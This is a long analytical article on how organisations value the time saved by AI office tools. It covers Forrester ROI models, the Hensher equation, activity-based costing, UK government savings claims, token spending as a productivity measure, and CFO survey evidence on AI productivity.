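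Research on AI doesn't provide a better number either. Suh and Oh found on-the-job leisure among Korean workers, which is a reason to doubt a very high capture rate, but their survey doesn't show how much of the remaining time went into useful work.

#### How much the guess matters

Forrester's model for Copilot gives benefits of $36.8 million over three years and costs of $17.1 million, both in present value, which means that the model counts later years for less. The return on investment is the net gain divided by the cost, or 116%. Saved time accounts for $18.8 million of the benefits, so the capture rate has a large effect on the result:

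| Capture rate for saved time | Return on investment |
|---|---|
| 100% | 226% |
| 50% (Forrester's choice) | 116% |
| 25% | 60% |
| 0% | 5% |

These alternatives leave everything else in the model unchanged, including a small item for faster training of new staff that also uses the 50% rate. The return at 0% is still slightly positive because the model includes $14.8 million of extra profit from better sales, an estimate based on the same interviews and survey.

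Some of Forrester's other choices are cautious. It counts training time at full cost but saved time at half. It also gets $38 an hour by dividing annual pay and overheads by 2,080 hours, which is 52 full weeks with no holidays. Dividing by 220 eight-hour days would give about $45. A company using its own figures could easily get a higher return than Forrester's, or a much lower one.

#### Who pays for the models

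Microsoft paid for the Copilot study, reviewed it and supplied the names of the customers Forrester interviewed. Forrester kept editorial control and ran its survey of 367 decision-makers through an outside firm. The Google study reports a return of 416% based on interviews with six people at five organisations that had already bought the product. Forrester took its figures for hours saved from these interviewees, who had relied on surveys of their own employees.

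Vendors buy these studies to help them sell. The 2022 study is an unusually clear example, because Forrester commissioned it to estimate the return on buying a Forrester study. In its model, a software company gains 60% more sales leads in the first six months and turns 2.5% of leads into customers instead of 1%. One marketing executive told Forrester that the top benefit was the ability "to help our champions justify the purchase of our solution". Vendors have little reason to commission, let alone publicise, a study they expect to show a loss.

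This makes the customers in the models a poor sample of customers in general, though it doesn't make the arithmetic wrong. Two months after the Google study, Forrester's *Three Years Into GenAI, Enterprises Are Still Chasing Its True Transformative Value* (2026) reported that most enterprises were struggling to turn AI adoption and spending into measurable business impact. Both findings can be true, because the vendor studies describe organisations that were pleased with what they had bought.

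A company can get a more accurate capture rate than the assumed 50% by checking what happened to the saved time. Nucleus Research gives the example of a legal department that believes it has saved 10% of its lawyers' time. The department should be able to find a matching change, such as 10% more legal work or a tenth of its lawyers moved to other jobs. If it finds only 3% more work, a capture rate of about 30% is more accurate.

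### Valuing rest as well as work

The standard formula gives no value to saved time that workers spend resting. This is reasonable for an employer measuring only its own gain, but it understates the total gain because workers benefit from an easier day even if the company doesn't.

The transport economist David Hensher worked on the same problem in the 1970s. Suppose an employee works nine hours in London and spends three hours on a train each way, all of it outside contracted hours. If a faster line cuts an hour from each journey, the employee can spend the extra two hours working or at home. Either use has some value, but to different people. In 1986 other researchers turned Hensher's ideas into what economists now call the Hensher equation, which Batley sets out as follows:

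VBTTS = (1 − r − pq) × MPL + MPF + (1 − r) × VW + r × VL

- VBTTS is the value of business travel time savings, here for one hour saved.
- r is the proportion of the saved time that goes to leisure.
- p is the proportion of the saved time that the employee would have spent working on the journey.
- q is how productive that work would have been compared with work at the normal workplace.
- MPL is the marginal product of an hour of the employee's work, in money.
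- MPF is what the employer gains in output when a shorter journey leaves the employee less tired.
- VW is how much more the employee values an hour of contracted work than an hour of travel.
- VL is how much more the employee values an hour of leisure than an hour of travel.

The part with MPL is the employer's gain in working time. It starts with the whole hour, then subtracts the share that goes to leisure and the work that the employee would have done on the train anyway. ITS Leeds, a transport research institute, gives two extremes in its review of the case for Britain's HS2 railway. If travellers work at full productivity for the whole journey, p and q are both 1, and moving that work from the train to the office gains the employer nothing. If they drink coffee and look out of the window, p is 0, and a saved hour spent working in the office is a full hour gained.

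The terms with VW and VL measure the employee's gain. An employee who hates travelling gains from a shorter journey even if they spend the whole saved hour working.

Governments have found the equation hard to use because they need good estimates of how people spend the time. When Batley wrote, a review had found nobody using the full equation, and Sweden and the Netherlands used a version that replaced VW and VL with a single value for the employee. Britain valued the time at the wage plus other employment costs, which is the standard formula with a capture rate of 100%. *Working while travelling*, which discusses transport projects in New South Wales, Australia, applies two corrections from the equation, one for work already done on the journey and one for saved time that goes to leisure.

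#### The analysts' saved time in the Hensher equation

The equation is not an established method for valuing time saved by AI, so this example is only an illustration. Drafting by hand takes the place of the train journey, so r is the share of saved drafting time that analysts spend resting. Leaving out tiredness, suppose that r is 0.5, an hour's marginal product is £60, and analysts value an hour of rest at £15 more than an hour of drafting. If they are equally happy drafting or doing the other work that replaces it, VW is zero. If drafting by hand has no useful side effects, p is also zero.

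Each saved hour is then worth £30 to the employer (half of £60) and £7.50 to the analyst (half of £15). Over the 6,967 hours the team saves in a year, the employer gains £209,000 and the analysts gain £52,250, for a total of £261,250. The standard formula at a 50% capture rate gives the same £209,000 for the employer but omits the analysts' gain.

Drafting by hand may well have side benefits, though, because an analyst who writes a report learns the material and may notice that a figure makes no sense. In the equation, this resembles work done on the train, since both are useful and happen during the time that would be saved. If it is worth a tenth of normal work (p = 0.1 and q = 1), the employer's gain falls from £30 to £24 an hour, or £167,200 a year. If the analysts also spent all the saved time resting, the employer would lose £6 an hour, because it would lose the learning and get no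 extra work.

Leisure at work differs from leisure gained through faster travel in where people can spend it. An hour saved on a train may be spent at home, but on-the-job leisure is spent at a desk, where an analyst can read the news but can't collect a child from school. It is probably worth less than free time at home. The company can't use the analysts' £52,250 to pay for licences unless happier staff stay longer or accept lower pay rises.

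### What unused time costs

Accountants approach the problem by asking what an employer pays for time it doesn't use. *Time-Driven Activity-Based Costing* (Kaplan and Anderson, 2004) describes a method for calculating what each activity costs a department. In older versions of the method, companies asked employees what percentage of their time they spent on each activity. The answers almost always added up to 100, because few people report idle time, so the cost of idle time was counted as part of the cost of the work.

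Kaplan and Anderson instead start with the hours available. Their example is a 28-employee customer service department that costs $560,000 a quarter. They count about 80% of paid time as practical capacity, which leaves room for breaks, training and conversation. That comes to 700,000 minutes, at $0.80 a minute. Managers then estimate how long each job takes: 8 minutes for an order, 44 for an inquiry and 50 for a credit check. The jobs in one quarter take 593,600 minutes. The remaining 106,400 minutes are unused capacity, which costs $85,120.

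They also consider a new database that cuts a credit check from 50 minutes to 20. The cost of a check falls from $40 to $16, plus a share of the price of the database. The department does 2,700 checks in the quarter, so it frees 81,000 minutes. But it still has 28 employees on the same pay. Unless they get other work or some of them leave, the cost of unused capacity rises by $64,800, to $149,920, and the department's total spending rises by the price of the database, even though each check looks much cheaper.

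The same calculation for the 100 analysts is again an illustration. Suppose each analyst supplies six usable hours a day, each of those hours costs £60, and the team was fully busy before it got Copilot. The table rounds hours to the nearest whole number.

| Situation | Hours on existing work | Hours on new work | Unused hours | Cost of unused hours | Total staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Copilot | 132,000 | 0 | 0 | £0 | £7,920,000 |
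| 19 minutes saved, no new work | 125,033 | 0 | 6,967 | £418,000 | £7,920,000 |
| 19 minutes saved, half refilled | 125,033 | 3,483 | 3,483 | £209,000 | £7,920,000 |

Here the £418,000 that the standard formula counts as a benefit is the cost of time the company pays for but doesn't use. It becomes a benefit only as managers fill the hours with something worthwhile or stop paying for them. The licences add £27,720 to the total in the two situations with Copilot, or 21p per usable hour.

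Unused time can be worth keeping. Kaplan and Anderson describe a manufacturer that found one of its plants was running at 27% of capacity. The vice president of operations kept the plant as it was because he expected to win a large contract that would otherwise have required new capacity. A team of analysts might likewise value slack in a quiet month if it avoids overtime before the annual report.

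The method needs reliable times for each job, which are easier to get for credit checks than for analysis. When a job varies, Kaplan and Anderson add minutes for each thing that slows it down. In their example, packing a chemical takes half a minute, plus 6.5 minutes if it needs special packaging and two more if it goes by air. A manager could estimate the time for a slide deck in the same way, adding time for new data or a second round of comments. But the manager would have to update the estimate as the tool improved, and it would still measure only how much time was free, not the value of another hour of analysis.

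### Prices, choices and decisions

Some methods avoid the hourly cost. A company can look at what an outside supplier would charge for the finished work, what people would pay for the tool, or what better information is worth.

#### The price of buying the work outside

If a freelancer would charge £250 for a slide deck and the company would otherwise have hired one, an AI-assisted deck of the same quality saves £250, minus what it costs to make. This method avoids guessing what analysts do with their time. But £250 is too high for a deck the company would never have bought, because by not hiring the freelancer, the company showed that the deck was worth less than that. The price also has to be current, because freelancers use AI too and may now charge less than they did in 2022.

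It is easy to count the same work twice, once as staff time and once at an outside supplier's price. Forrester's 2022 study credited a client with saving $24,883 of staff time and $50,000 of agency fees on marketing material it no longer had to produce. Both savings are real if the staff and the agency would have split the job, but the study should have counted only one if either could have done all of it, because the client would have paid only once.

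#### What employers or workers would pay

Economists can also estimate willingness to pay, the most somebody would give up to have something. Britain's 2014–15 study of travel time, discussed by the International Transport Forum, used this approach for business trips. For an AI tool, researchers could ask employers to choose between licences that differ in price and features. Alternatively, a company could make departments pay for licences from their own budgets and see how many they keep as the price rises.

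A single purchase shows, at most, the minimum the buyer thinks the tool is worth. An employer that knowingly renews 100 licences at £277.20 each presumably thinks they are worth at least £27,720, but they could be worth £30,000 or £3 million. The employer could also be mistaken. An executive who renews because competitors have the same tool, or because nobody has checked whether staff use it, hasn't revealed the value of any saved time.

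Workers may value the tool for their own reasons, such as less tedious drafting or a calmer afternoon. To measure this value in money, researchers could ask analysts to choose between a job with the tool and the same job without it for £300 more a year. Anyone who chooses the job with the tool values it at £300 a year or more. Researchers can reasonably add this value to the employer's figure only if the worker isn't also counting on a bonus for higher output, because the employer's figure would already include that output.

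#### Better or earlier decisions

An analysis that changes a decision can be worth far more than the time it took. Suppose a company is about to spend £500,000 on a project that has a one-in-five chance of being a complete waste. Its usual analysis would catch a bad project 50% of the time, and a more thorough analysis done with AI would catch it 60% of the time. The improvement is worth £10,000 on average (£500,000 × 0.2 × 0.1), even if it saves no time.

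Speed can matter in the same way. If a price change adds £2,000 of profit a day, making it three days sooner is worth £6,000. But a faster analysis adds nothing when the date of the decision is fixed. A persuasive analysis that contains an error can also make the decision worse. Few companies record what they would have decided without a particular analysis, so these estimates are usually the most speculative.

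#### Counting each gain once

The table lists the data that each method needs, and the figures that a company shouldn't add to the result.

| Method | Data needed | Do not also add |
|---|---|---|
| Outside price | Recent quotes for work of equal quality, and evidence that the company would have bought it | Staff time saved on the same work |
| Employer's willingness to pay | Choices at several different prices | Saved hours or extra sales that the buyer had already expected |
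| Workers' willingness to pay | Choices between jobs with different pay, with and without the tool | The value of rest from the Hensher equation |
| Better or earlier decisions | What managers would have decided without the analysis, when, and with what result | The value of the saved hours that went into the analysis |

Forrester's model for Copilot avoids a common form of double counting. It counts extra profit from sales separately and excludes sales, marketing and customer service staff from the calculation of saved time. Otherwise, an hour that a salesperson saved and then spent winning a customer would count once as saved time, at $38 adjusted for the capture rate, and again as profit on the sale.

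If an analyst saves two hours on a slide deck and spends them on a pitch that brings in £10,000 of profit, the company gains £10,000. Adding £120 for the two hours would count the same gain twice. If the pitch fails and the analyst had nothing more useful to do, the gain is zero, although the standard formula would still give £120.

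## What finance departments accept as a saving

A cashable saving lets an organisation cut a budget or spend the money on something else, while a non-cashable benefit may have a money value but releases no money. A finance director told that an AI tool saved £418,000 of analysts' time will ask which budget can now be cut. If none can, the £418,000 is a non-cashable benefit.

When British government departments report savings, the *Government Efficiency Framework (GEF) Summary, key definitions and criteria guide* tells finance directors and budget holders to separate cash-releasing efficiencies from the rest. According to the government's *10 Year Efficiency Projections*, a cash-releasing efficiency delivers the same output at a lower cost, and a non-cash-releasing one delivers higher output for the same spending. *Efficiency reporting* (2025), a Treasury paper for the Financial Reporting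 Advisory Board, adds that an efficiency should not harm outputs or outcomes. By that standard, leaving a post empty is a cut rather than an efficiency if the department then answers letters more slowly.

If AI tools help civil servants finish their drafts sooner, but the department produces nothing more and spends nothing less, the saved time fits neither definition. The department has to show higher output before it can claim even a non-cash-releasing efficiency.

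An avoided cost is money that the organisation would otherwise have spent. How a finance department treats it depends mainly on whether the money was already in an approved budget. If it was, the manager can return it, and the saving is cashable. If the manager only says that the team would have asked for another analyst, there is no budgeted money to return.

| Type of gain | Office example | What a finance department can check |
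|---|---|---|
| Cashable saving | A team stops paying an agency to take minutes | The agency's last invoice and the smaller budget |
| Non-cashable benefit | The same staff answer 110 letters a week instead of 100 | The number of letters, the staffing and the spending |
| Avoided cost | A manager drops a plan to hire an analyst for a growing workload | Whether the approved budget included the post |

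### From spare hours to a smaller budget

The 100 analysts who each save 19 minutes a day free 6,967 hours a year. If they work eight-hour days, that is almost the working time of four people. With AI, the year's work takes 169,033 hours. Ninety-seven analysts supply 170,720 hours and 96 supply 168,960, so the team could manage without three analysts but not quite without four.

The company saves no money until somebody leaves. Suppose three analysts resign, at the end of March, June and September, and the manager fills none of the posts. In the first year, the company avoids nine, six and three months of their pay, or 18 months in total. The £60 loaded hourly cost exaggerates the saving because it includes overheads such as rent, which don't fall when a desk is empty. If pay, employer taxes and pension make up £48 of the £60, each unfilled post saves £84,480 a year, and the first-year saving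 is £126,720. Subtracting £27,720 for licences leaves £99,000, about a quarter of the £390,280 that the standard formula gives when it counts every saved hour. In each later year, the saving after licences would be about £226,000.

The remaining analysts would have to spend three-quarters of the saved hours on the work of those who left, leaving little time for rest or better drafts. Relying on self-reports is also risky. If the true saving were ten minutes a day, the team would be about 1,600 hours short each year, nearly one full-time analyst's work.

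Freed hours save money sooner when they replace overtime or contractors, because the company buys these in small amounts. If the analysts take over 40 days of work from a contractor who charges £500 a day, the company saves £20,000 and uses only 320 of the freed hours. A consultancy whose clients want more work could sell 500 of the hours at £150 each for £75,000, though this would appear as revenue rather than a saving.

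Large organisations can document savings of this kind. In House of Commons evidence on government efficiency, a witness said auditors had checked £4.4 billion of savings for 2021–22, of which £3.4 billion was cashable and about £1 billion was not. The savings claimed for AI have been much harder to classify as cashable or non-cashable.

### The £45 billion estimate

In January 2025, a British government review estimated that full digitisation could bring the public sector more than £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits. The title of the press release, *Archaic tech sees public sector miss £45 billion annual savings*, mentioned only savings.

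A question in the House of Lords asked how much of the total would be cashable. The answer, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Electronic Government* (2025), expected "a sizable proportion" but gave no figure. It divided the estimate into £36 billion from automating routine tasks, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion from reducing fraud. (These add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding.)

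The department, known as DSIT, told a parliamentary committee that its method for calculating the £36 billion assumed the automation of all routine tasks, according to the chair in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Verdict quotes DSIT's note on the method, which says the analysis "does not assess the current feasibility" of automating the tasks with existing AI. The figure is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

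Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told the same committee that the government would struggle to save £45 billion in cash without serious cuts to staff or capital spending, because most of its money goes on salaries and infrastructure. Davies thought improving services by that amount within existing budgets was more achievable.

Treasury ministers did not commit to the number. When asked whether official forecasts included it, Livermore (2025), in *Electronic Government*, called it a long-term potential benefit and left the independent forecaster to judge its fiscal effect. Jones (2025), in *Public Sector*, gave much the same reason for leaving it out of that year's Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets. Jones pointed instead to a requirement that every department deliver savings and efficiencies of at least 5% by 2028–29.

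The efficiencies in departments' plans are far smaller. Davies put the total at about £8 billion or £9 billion. The *OVFM Report*, by the Office for Value for Money, a temporary government unit that worked on the plans, puts it at almost £14 billion a year by 2028–29. Even the higher total is less than a third of £45 billion, and it includes efficiencies that have nothing to do with AI. Yet Narayan (2025), a DSIT minister, still cited the £45 billion in *Artificial Intelligence* when asked in September 2025 how AI might affect public expenditure.

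### What became of the 26 minutes

In June 2025, ministers began citing the result of the civil service's Copilot trial. A statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) put the average saving at 26 minutes a day and said AI tools were freeing civil servants to work on priorities of greater value to taxpayers.

Verdict objected that none of the trial's £50 million was cashable, quoting the analyst Gavin Sneddon: "Time saved is added value. It is not a saving." Sneddon argued that it becomes a saving only when an employer makes staff redundant. That is too strict, since leaving a vacancy unfilled or spending less on contractors also frees money. But someone still has to decide to make those cuts, and Verdict found no obvious way to reduce staff in the uses that the trial described.

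The government partly accepted the point in September. In Hansard's *Civil Service* (2025), the official record of a Lords exchange, a minister agreed that "time saving is not productivity". Citing studies from elsewhere, the minister expected half of any saved time to go to core tasks, a quarter to strategic and creative work, and a quarter to well-being. On that split, the 26 minutes saved each day would become 19.5 minutes of extra work and 6.5 minutes of benefit to staff. That could benefit the public, but it would not reduce any budget. The government had meanwhile committed £573 million to AI tools and consulting over the next few years.

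A month later, the health department announced "unprecedented time and cost savings" from a Copilot trial with more than 30,000 NHS staff. Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?* reports that the main result was 43 minutes saved per person per day, and that the department never published its method. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether staff estimated the minutes themselves or whether any costs fell.

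Departments would find it hard to trace the minutes saved even if they tried. *Government services* (2025), a report by the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, found that most departments don't understand the costs of their services well enough. The civil service also has no standard policy on recording staff time. A department that doesn't know how many hours it spends on each application can't show that Copilot reduced them.

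Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, the committee's chair, asked the Cabinet Office in a letter of 5 March how the "curiously specific" 26 minutes had been calculated (House of Commons, *AI efficiencies*, 2026). The trial's published report had already explained this. He also asked the harder questions of how time savings would turn into benefits for the public sector and whether these would outweigh the costs of licences, training, maintenance and cyber security.

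The reply came from DSIT, which had taken over the Government Digital Service, the body that ran the trial. Its permanent secretary wrote to Clifton-Brown on 23 March, the committee's deadline, and the committee published the letter on 20 April (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026).

The £45 billion estimate remained in dispute. In June, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) named hype as one of four barriers to digital government and gave the unsupported estimate as an example. Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* reports that the government now plans to close the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Another department will then have to take responsibility for the estimate.

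### An exact bill and an estimated benefit

Companies have the same difficulty turning saved time into cash, and fewer of their leaders now expect to cut jobs to do so. In a global survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026), the share of chief executives who expected AI investment to reduce headcount fell from 46% in January 2025 to 24% that December, when 69% expected to maintain or increase their current staffing. A company can still benefit by hiring fewer people as it grows than it otherwise would, but most of that benefit is an avoided cost.

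AI tools are at a disadvantage in a budget review because the finance department has an invoice for the price of the tool, while the manager defending it has only an estimate of what the saved time is worth. The reviewer knows that cutting the tool will save the licence fee, but not whether any benefit will be lost. The reviewer may therefore cut a useful tool, or keep a useless one because its users give persuasive examples.

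A company knows exactly what its AI tools cost only once the bill arrives. *Half of UK CEOs rank AI as a top productivity driver* (Shrini, 2026) reports an October EY survey of 100 British chief executives. Half ranked AI tools among their top three sources of productivity gains over the past year, but only 14% had a full, real-time view of what the tools cost. Another 32% reported significant gaps in their ability to judge the return. Charges based on use are especially hard to predict, because a pilot in which an agent answers a few hundred customer emails gives little idea of what it would cost to answer every email.

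With 100 respondents, the 14% could easily be off by seven points. Chief executives may also know less about software bills than their finance directors do. But EY (2026) found a related problem in a separate survey that included 51 chief executives of British financial firms. Limited use of standard AI metrics was one of the obstacles to a return on AI investment.

Usage-based AI bills can quickly exceed a company's budget. According to *The cost of being half-hearted in AI*, a TechRadar opinion article by the head of a software consultancy, Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in about four months, while around 5,000 engineers were using Anthropic's coding tool. Uber's president and chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said the spending was becoming "harder to justify". Agarwal and colleagues quote him as saying that the link between this spending and the features Uber ships "is not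 there yet".

Uber knew what it had spent on AI, but it couldn't observe what its engineers would have built without it, so Macdonald's comments don't show that the tools failed. Uber had also made this harder to judge by ranking teams on how much they used AI, which encouraged them to use it whether or not the work needed it. Uber has since capped AI use, as have Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

### What token spending measures

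Some companies use their AI bill as a measure of productivity because it is the most precise number available. AI providers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. The JetBrains study by Agarwal and colleagues measured engineers' AI use in tokens for five weeks in the summer of 2026, so its data can be used to test this practice.

Engineers with similar output used very different numbers of tokens. The researchers sorted the engineers' weeks into five groups by number of code changes. Within each group, token use at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that at the 10th. Differences between individuals accounted for 79% of the variation in weekly token use, and roles and teams did not help predict it. A manager who ranks engineers by token use will mainly learn who likes working with AI agents.

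Weeks with no code changes accounted for only 4% of tokens. But after estimating what each engineer would have spent in a week without changes, the researchers concluded that up to about two-fifths of all tokens did not vary with the number of changes. A finance director would be wrong to count all of that share as waste, because it includes research and planning as well as failed attempts.

Dividing the bill by output, which some software vendors present as a return on investment, creates new problems. In a week with twice the usual number of code changes, an engineer used about 20% more tokens, so tokens per change fell by 40%. The engineer would look much more efficient simply because the week was busy. When a new AI model arrived during the study, weeks spent mostly on it used about 45% more tokens for the same number of changes. A company's ratio could therefore get worse after an upgrade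 even if its engineers were working just as well.

In the company's survey of 412 employees, technical staff said in 91% of their evaluations that the coding agents had saved them time that week. The typical saving was about ten hours, but it varied with how broadly people used the agents. The median was three hours for those who used an agent only for coding, and ten for those who also used it for two or more other activities, such as research or planning. In 58% of evaluations, people said they had taken on work they would otherwise have skipped, so some of the ten hours may come from that extra work.

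Nobody outside the company checked the hours. Researchers from two American universities worked on the study, but the survey was anonymous, so they couldn't match each person's answers with their token use or code changes. JetBrains also sells AI coding tools, so its staff may be unusually skilled with them or inclined to like them. Ten hours is a quarter of a 40-hour week, and a finance department would reasonably expect a gain that large to show up in something the company counts.

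Agarwal and colleagues recommend using token counts to track resources and plan budgets, not to judge engineers. They suggest recording which task each AI session served, so that a company can compare the cost with the result. An analyst's employer could similarly attach a project code to each request, then see what the AI work on a pitch cost and whether the pitch won the customer.

### Turnaround times, backlogs and other substitutes

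Companies that can't put a reliable money value on saved time often track operational measures instead. These reflect the work more directly than survey answers do, but staff can improve most of them without doing anything useful.

| Measure | What it can show | How staff can improve the figure without better work |
|---|---|---|
| Turnaround time | How long a customer or colleague waits | Start the clock late, or send an incomplete answer that leads to a second request |
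| Backlog | Whether the team keeps up with demand | Close old requests without answering them, or combine several into one |
| Bids submitted | Whether the company competes for more contracts | Send weak bids for contracts it has little chance of winning |
| Error rate | Whether faster work is still accurate | Check less, so that fewer errors come to light |
| Usage count | Whether staff use the tool, and what drives the bill | Make unnecessary requests, or let an agent run for no reason |

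Usage counts are the weakest of these because they measure inputs to the work rather than its results. They are also easy to inflate. At JetBrains, text written by the AI made up less than 1% of all tokens. Most of the rest was earlier material that the software sent to the model again with each new request, so an engineer could raise the count by keeping one long conversation going all day.

Salesforce nevertheless set minimum monthly spending targets for its engineers, and a Meta employee built a dashboard on which colleagues competed to use the most tokens. The dashboard came down after press reports about it, and Meta later told engineers it would not use token counts to evaluate their impact. Amazon closed its own leaderboard and called token use a "deeply flawed" measure. Agarwal and colleagues note that the evidence that employees inflate their usage is still anecdotal. Their results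 suggest that tokens would be a poor measure of output even if nobody inflated their usage, since JetBrains had set no target that would encourage it.

Output targets can be expensive too. Agarwal and colleagues cite a company that required its engineers to double the number of code changes they completed. They did, but AI spending rose at least twentyfold. A finance department would need to know what the extra changes were worth before calling this a productivity gain.

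The number of bids has a similar weakness. Suppose a consultancy used to submit 20 bids a month and win five. With AI it submits 40 and still wins five, so its success rate has halved and senior staff have twice as many bids to review. If it wins seven, finance can count the profit on two extra contracts. That gain may not last, because competitors can also use AI to write more bids for the same contracts.

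Turnaround time and error rates are more useful when measured together, since staff can improve one at the expense of the other. Someone outside the team could check a random sample of finished work each month, which would stop the team from lowering its error rate by checking less carefully. If the company measures backlogs, it also needs to record incoming requests, because a backlog also shrinks when demand falls. To credit AI with an improvement in any of these measures, the company also needs to compare the team with a similar one that doesn't have the tool.

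Shrini recommends timing the work for two weeks before introducing a tool, estimating the tool's cost at full use, and comparing both with the results after 90 days. Shrini's company, Wyrework, sells this kind of measurement, but the advice is sensible. Two weeks may be too short for a finance team whose workload peaks at the end of each quarter. The most useful step may be agreeing, before the tool arrives, what the team will do with the time it saves. If a manager promises in January that a contractor's work will end in June, the finance department can check in July whether the contractor's invoices have stopped.

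## What executives report about productivity, revenue and costs

A finance department can check whether the company has stopped paying a particular contractor, but it has no comparable record of AI's effect on the whole company, so economists and consulting firms survey executives, who at least see all the accounts. The results seem hard to reconcile. In one survey, only about one in nine executives credited AI with any change in sales per employee. In another from around the same time, 44% of chief executives said AI had raised revenue or cut costs.

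### Two productivity figures from one questionnaire

For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 senior finance executives in the United States, most of them chief financial officers (CFOs). The panel of The CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, supplied 602 of them. The others came from two business networks and Duke's alumni. All responded between November 2025 and mid-January 2026. The median firm had 118 employees and annual revenue of $46 million, according to the study's *Internet Appendix* (2026).

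The executives said how their firm's use of AI had affected a list of outcomes over the past 12 months, and how they expected it to affect them over the next 12. The list included output per worker, revenue and total employment. The reported productivity gain is the executive's direct answer about output per worker. The researchers calculated the implied productivity gain from the other two answers:

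Implied productivity gain = AI-attributed change in revenue − AI-attributed change in employment

Both changes are in per cent and include only what the executive credits to AI. The paper uses logarithms, Δln(Y/L) = ΔlnY − ΔlnL, where Y is revenue and L is employment. For small changes, this is almost the same as subtracting the percentage change in employment from the percentage change in revenue.

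| Productivity gain from AI | Average, 2025 | Median, 2025 | Average expected for 2026 | Median expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 1.8% | 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Implied | 0.6% | 0% | 1.8% | 0% |

A minority of firms produced the 2025 averages. At least half of the executives reported no gain in output per worker, and at least three-quarters of firms had an implied gain of zero or less. (The paper also gives "median" implied gains for 2026 of 1.62% at small firms and 2.41% at large ones. These are almost certainly averages, since together they work out at the overall average of 1.8%.)

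The implied gain is also a self-report, although it sounds like a figure from company accounts. A CFO knows the company's revenue and headcount but has to judge how much of any change in them AI caused.

### A faster finance team that scores zero

Suppose 12 of the 118 employees at a median-sized firm work in finance and planning, and AI lets them produce a quarter more reports, forecasts and slide decks in the same hours. They are about a tenth of the staff, so output per worker across the firm rises by roughly 2.5%. The CFO chooses "increased somewhat (1 to 5%)", which the researchers count as 3%.

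But customers don't buy the reports and nobody leaves, so the CFO answers "little to no change" for both revenue and employment. The implied productivity gain is 0% − 0% = 0%. The team is faster, but the firm earns no more per employee. The table shows how the result depends on what the firm does next.

| What the firm does after the speed-up | AI-attributed change in revenue | AI-attributed change in employment | Implied gain |
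|---|---|---|---|
| Produces more internal reports | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Uses the time to win more business | +3% | 0% | 3% |
| Leaves posts empty | 0% | −3% | 3% |
| Wins more business and hires in proportion | +3% | +3% | 0% |
| Charges customers less for the same work | −3% | 0% | −3% |

The last two rows show how the formula can miss a benefit. A firm that grows with AI and hires to keep up benefits, but its revenue per employee doesn't change. A firm that passes its savings on to customers looks less productive, although it does the same work with the same people.

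The implied gain in 2025 came almost entirely from revenue, because executives thought AI had barely changed headcount. For 2026, firms with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7%, while smaller firms expected it to increase employment by 0.08%. After weighting the answers to match the American economy, Baslandze and colleagues estimate a loss of about 500,000 jobs, less than 0.4% of the workforce.

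The formula also leaves out the cost of the AI tools. If AI raises a firm's revenue by 1% and headcount stays the same, the implied gain is 1% whether the firm spent $10,000 or $1 million. Most firms spend little. The median large firm expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, and the median smaller firm $12,500.

Baslandze and colleagues calculated how much of the implied gain came from capital deepening, which means giving each worker more equipment and software. They multiplied the AI-attributed change in capital per worker by 0.2 to 0.4, depending on how much the sector relies on capital. Capital deepening accounted for only about 15% of the gain, whereas in the computer boom of the 1990s it contributed about as much as all other improvements combined. The difference is partly due to accounting, because most of the AI spending goes on subscriptions, services and training, which firms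 record as expenses. *AI, productivity, and work*, a summary of the study, compares this to renting capital from the technology companies that own it.

### Better decisions, but little change in costs

Executives said AI improved how people work more than it raised revenue or cut costs. The table gives the average change they attributed to AI in 2025.

| Outcome | Firms with fewer than 500 employees | Firms with 500 or more |
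|---|---|---|
| Speed or accuracy of decisions | +2.05% | +1.60% |
| Output per worker | +1.67% | +2.10% |
| Time spent on high-value tasks | +1.51% | +1.16% |
| Customer satisfaction | +0.82% | +0.94% |
| Revenue | +0.54% | +1.04% |
| Operating costs other than labour | +0.16% | +0.03% |
| Total employment | −0.01% | −0.01% |

A 2% improvement in decisions is hard to interpret, and few executives can have measured one, so the ranking of the answers is more informative than their size. That ranking is what we would expect if AI mostly speeds up internal work such as budgeting and reporting.

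Firms that had invested in AI rated their motives from 0 (not important) to 4 (extremely important). Production efficiency scored highest at 2.9, followed by labour productivity and better decisions at 2.7 each, while cutting labour costs scored only 2.0. Implied gains in 2025 were about 0.8 percentage points higher at firms that considered new or better products very important, and also at firms that considered reaching and serving customers very important. Rating production efficiency as very important had no detectable association with implied gains that year, but it was associated with a larger expected gain in 2026.

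Baslandze and colleagues conclude that AI raises productivity mainly through innovation and demand. That may be true, but they measure productivity as revenue per employee, which favours this result. Revenue per employee rises when a firm uses AI to win customers, but not when it uses AI to finish reports sooner, however many hours that saves.

Firms that invested in AI in 2025 had an implied gain one percentage point higher than those that didn't, but among the investors, larger budgets did not go with detectably larger gains that year. Perhaps a few cheap subscriptions provide most of the early benefit. It is also possible that well-run firms both try AI and increase their revenue, and that their executives give AI too much credit.

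### Delayed revenue or too much optimism?

Baslandze and colleagues think the reported gain is probably larger than the implied one because revenue may arrive later, as in the J-curve, and because some benefits may be quality improvements that customers don't yet pay for.

Their best evidence for a delay is that the gains executives reported for 2025 closely match the implied gains for 2026 in all four sectors they studied. Both average 1.8% overall, which would fit a lag of about a year between faster work and higher revenue. But the implied gains for 2026 were forecasts by the same people in the same questionnaire. An executive who is enthusiastic about AI could report a productivity gain for 2025 and predict a financial gain for 2026. The executives also expected the reported gain to rise to 3.0% in 2026, so the gap between the two measures would stay at 1.2 percentage points.

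Executives' reports of higher customer satisfaction could reflect unmeasured improvements in quality. They could also reflect optimism, because someone who likes the technology may answer every question favourably. Baslandze and colleagues list optimism among the limits of their survey.

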